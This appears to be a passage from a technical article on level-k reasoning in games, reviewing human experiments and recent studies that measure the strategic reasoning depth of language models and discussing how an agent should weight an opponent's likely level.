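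Both I-POMDPs fit well, and allowing for the opponent's errors made a significant difference to the fit only for choices against the myopic opponent. But the random model also fit that group fairly well, so these participants must have scored close to chance on average. They may have started out expecting a cleverer opponent and slowly corrected themselves. The super-predictive group is much stronger evidence for nested reasoning, since random choice fits it very badly and fictitious play has about nine times the error of an I-POMDP.

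### One action, several explanations

Suppose drivers wait in 70 per cent of encounters at the crossing, where a level-0 driver waits and a level-1 driver goes. At least three different populations of drivers would produce this figure. They would behave differently if all the penalties doubled, or if the barrier were lowered, which makes going a mistake whatever the other car does.

| Population | Wait at the crossing | Wait if penalties double | Wait at the barrier |
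|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at level 0, 30% at level 1 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| All at level 0, choosing by softmax | 70% | 84% | depends on the penalty |
| 40% at level 0, 60% random | 70% | 70% | 70% |

No amount of data from the ordinary crossing can separate these explanations. The barrier serves the same purpose as the catch games, and varying the stakes separates softmax errors from random play. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, show that levels and noise are also closely related in theory. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a model in which players differ in how reliably they choose the better action and underestimate how reliably others choose it.

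A low level also need not mean limited ability. The game theorists in the table surely knew that the equilibrium is zero, but they guessed 19 on average, presumably because they expected others to guess higher. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) tests experimentally whether people stop because they can't reason further, without using a separate measure of sophistication.

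### Language models in small games

*CHBench*, by Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), applied the same kind of analysis to six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models played one another in 15 games for 30 rounds each, which gave 14,400 choices. The prompt required them to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that four levels are enough to describe the models' play: random play, which they count as the lowest level, and levels 0 to 2. Adding another level hardly improved the fit, and the predicted strategies at the top two levels were almost identical.

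However, the games may explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the 15, defecting is the best response to any strategy, so every level from 0 upward defects. Camerer and colleagues point out more generally that once one level plays a pure equilibrium strategy, all higher levels play it too. Adding a level then cannot improve the fit, however deeply the model reasons.

The estimates also depend on which hierarchy the researchers fit. Counting random play as 0 steps, the models averaged between 0.66 and 1.13 steps under the strict hierarchy, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average. When each level responds to a mixture of the lower ones, the range was 0.44 to 1.25, and Llama was a distant third. Showing the models the history of play raised the averages under the strict hierarchy to between 1.03 and 1.54. A model could improve this way just by responding to its opponent's most frequent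 action. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) notes that work of this kind tests for strategic reasoning in models but doesn't isolate the mechanism behind it.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compares people with four open-weight models on 144 two-player games with two actions, which cover every possible ranking of payoffs. The people, two versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all fitted best near level 0, with random play counted separately. GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fitted near level 1. In games with two equilibria, such as the crossing, pairs of GPT-OSS players coordinated 44 to 56 per cent of the time, about as often as people, while the other models did so 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

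Ferraz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could detect which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but not which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. One would expect this from a level-0 planner, which needs only its own payoffs, but the result was the same for GPT-OSS, which plays as if it predicts its opponent. However, the researchers recorded its activations only after it had finished reasoning, and a simple classifier can miss information that the activations contain. They warn that a higher fitted level does not show that a model reasons more deeply inside.

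### Ten steps on request

Language models can reason much further when a prompt tells them how their opponent thinks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, from August 2026, tested four models with games in which each number of reasoning steps leads to a different action, up to at least nine steps.

In one game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that number, plus 24 if it is two below the opponent's or 8 if it is one below. A naive player picks 70. The best response is 68, the best response to that is 66, and ten steps lead to 50. A model could find these best responses by subtracting two each time. To rule that out, a five-player ring game uses the irregular sequence 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

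The prompt described the opponent's reasoning in one condition, and the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves in the other. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended number of steps, averaged over all depths tested.

| Model | 50–70 game: told / history | All-pay auction: told / history | Demand game: told / history | Ring game: told / history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
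| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When told about the opponent, three of the models were usually right. Sonnet was right about half the time, but at least 91 per cent of its answers in every game were within one step of the right answer. The researchers checked each step in the models' written reasoning and found that Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but beyond four steps it usually stopped one short. For example, it would choose 60 against an opponent that would also choose 60, when the right answer was 58. The researchers therefore rejected the explanation that it made one wrong best response and carried the error up the chain.

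The prompts also switched at that point from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving its level as a number, so the wording may have caused the miscount. A player who stops one step short loses only the bonus in this game, but at the crossing the same error reverses the action and can cause a crash.

The poor results with histories are probably misleading, because the researchers generated each history with softmax noise but scored answers against the opponent's single most likely action. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims total 20 or less, each player gets its full claim. Otherwise the lower claimant gets 80 per cent of its claim and the other gets nothing. A naive player claims 20, a player one level up claims 19, and the answer scored as correct against that second player is 18.

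By the study's own formula, however, that opponent claims 19 only 41 per cent of the time and usually claims less. Claiming 18 against this opponent earns 5.9 on average and claiming 15 earns 10.5, so the study's scoring would count a perfect response to the history as wrong.

The same calculation explains the pattern in the other games. In the all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids, the best reply to the noisy history is usually one above the scored answer, and the models were within one step of the scored answer in 78 to 90 per cent of trials. In the 50–70 game, the opponent nearly always takes its most likely action, so the scored answer is the best reply, and the models did well.

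### Do language models hold one level?

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 draft, Teo argues that a language model retrieves a reasoning level associated with the type of game and keeps it from round to round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size. The models also failed to cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt included a reminder that it was the last.

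This shows that the models adapted differently from people, but it is weak evidence about their level. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who contributes it, so contributing nothing is the best response whatever the others do, and a planner at any level would do so. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives more direct evidence of slow adaptation, since language models responded to changes more slowly than people in repeated rock, paper, scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. However, the models in CHBench played at noticeably higher fitted levels once they could see the history.

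Teo's results for the guessing game illustrate the identification problem. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If reasoning starts from an average guess of 50, this is less than a third of a step, but if it starts from 100, the highest possible guess, it is exactly two steps, since 100 × (2/3)² = 44.44. The three-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.91 when its weights were stored in four bits and about 44.5 when they were stored in eight. A guess of 0.91 is almost ten steps from 50, but coarser rounding of the weights is unlikely to have increased the model's depth of reasoning.

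### Choosing the weights

For a person about whom i knows nothing, an average of 1.5 steps is a reasonable starting estimate. With that average, a planner that considers only random play and levels 0 and 1 would give them weights of 28, 41 and 31 per cent. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that the average must be fixed before predicting play in a new game. Since estimates vary so much between groups, i should treat the average as uncertain and revise it from play. The fitted I-POMDPs also suggest that people will change their behaviour slowly when they are trying to work out i's level.

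The random share needs more care than the levels. If random drivers at the crossing go half the time, the risk falls below i's 1 per cent limit only when the average exceeds 3.9 steps, which is more than the estimate for game theorists. But people who guess at random in a laboratory do not drive into junctions at random. With softmax errors, even a low λ of 0.1 gives a level-0 driver only a 0.7 per cent chance of going by mistake. Since the evidence from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues favours noise that depends on the game, a softmax fitted to similar situations is probably a better choice than a random share.

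People also adjust their play to the opponent they think they face. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons of people and language models, includes an experiment in which people chose significantly lower numbers in the guessing game against language models than against other people. If j knows that i is a machine, weights measured in games between people may be too low. Adding levels alone does not solve this, though. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament in which players divided a budget of 100 among nine contests. Deeper reasoning did not steadily improve results, and people beat language models because their strategies were better suited to the opponents they met.

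In a human population, the weights on levels describe differences between individuals. Teo found that identical copies of a language model concentrate on one or two guesses, and that raising the temperature spreads the guesses without producing the human mixture of levels. If agent i meets many copies of one model, i's weights should therefore mostly represent uncertainty about the level the copies share, and i should apply what it learns from one copy to the next.

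A single published average is not enough to set the reasoning level of a language model, because the same model can play near level 0 when it must answer immediately and carry out ten steps of reasoning when a prompt describes its opponent. A designer can instead test the model in advance with the same prompt, history and room for written reasoning that it will have in use. The test should include some situations where the candidate levels lead to different actions and some where they all lead to the same action, so that any other action can be identified as an error.
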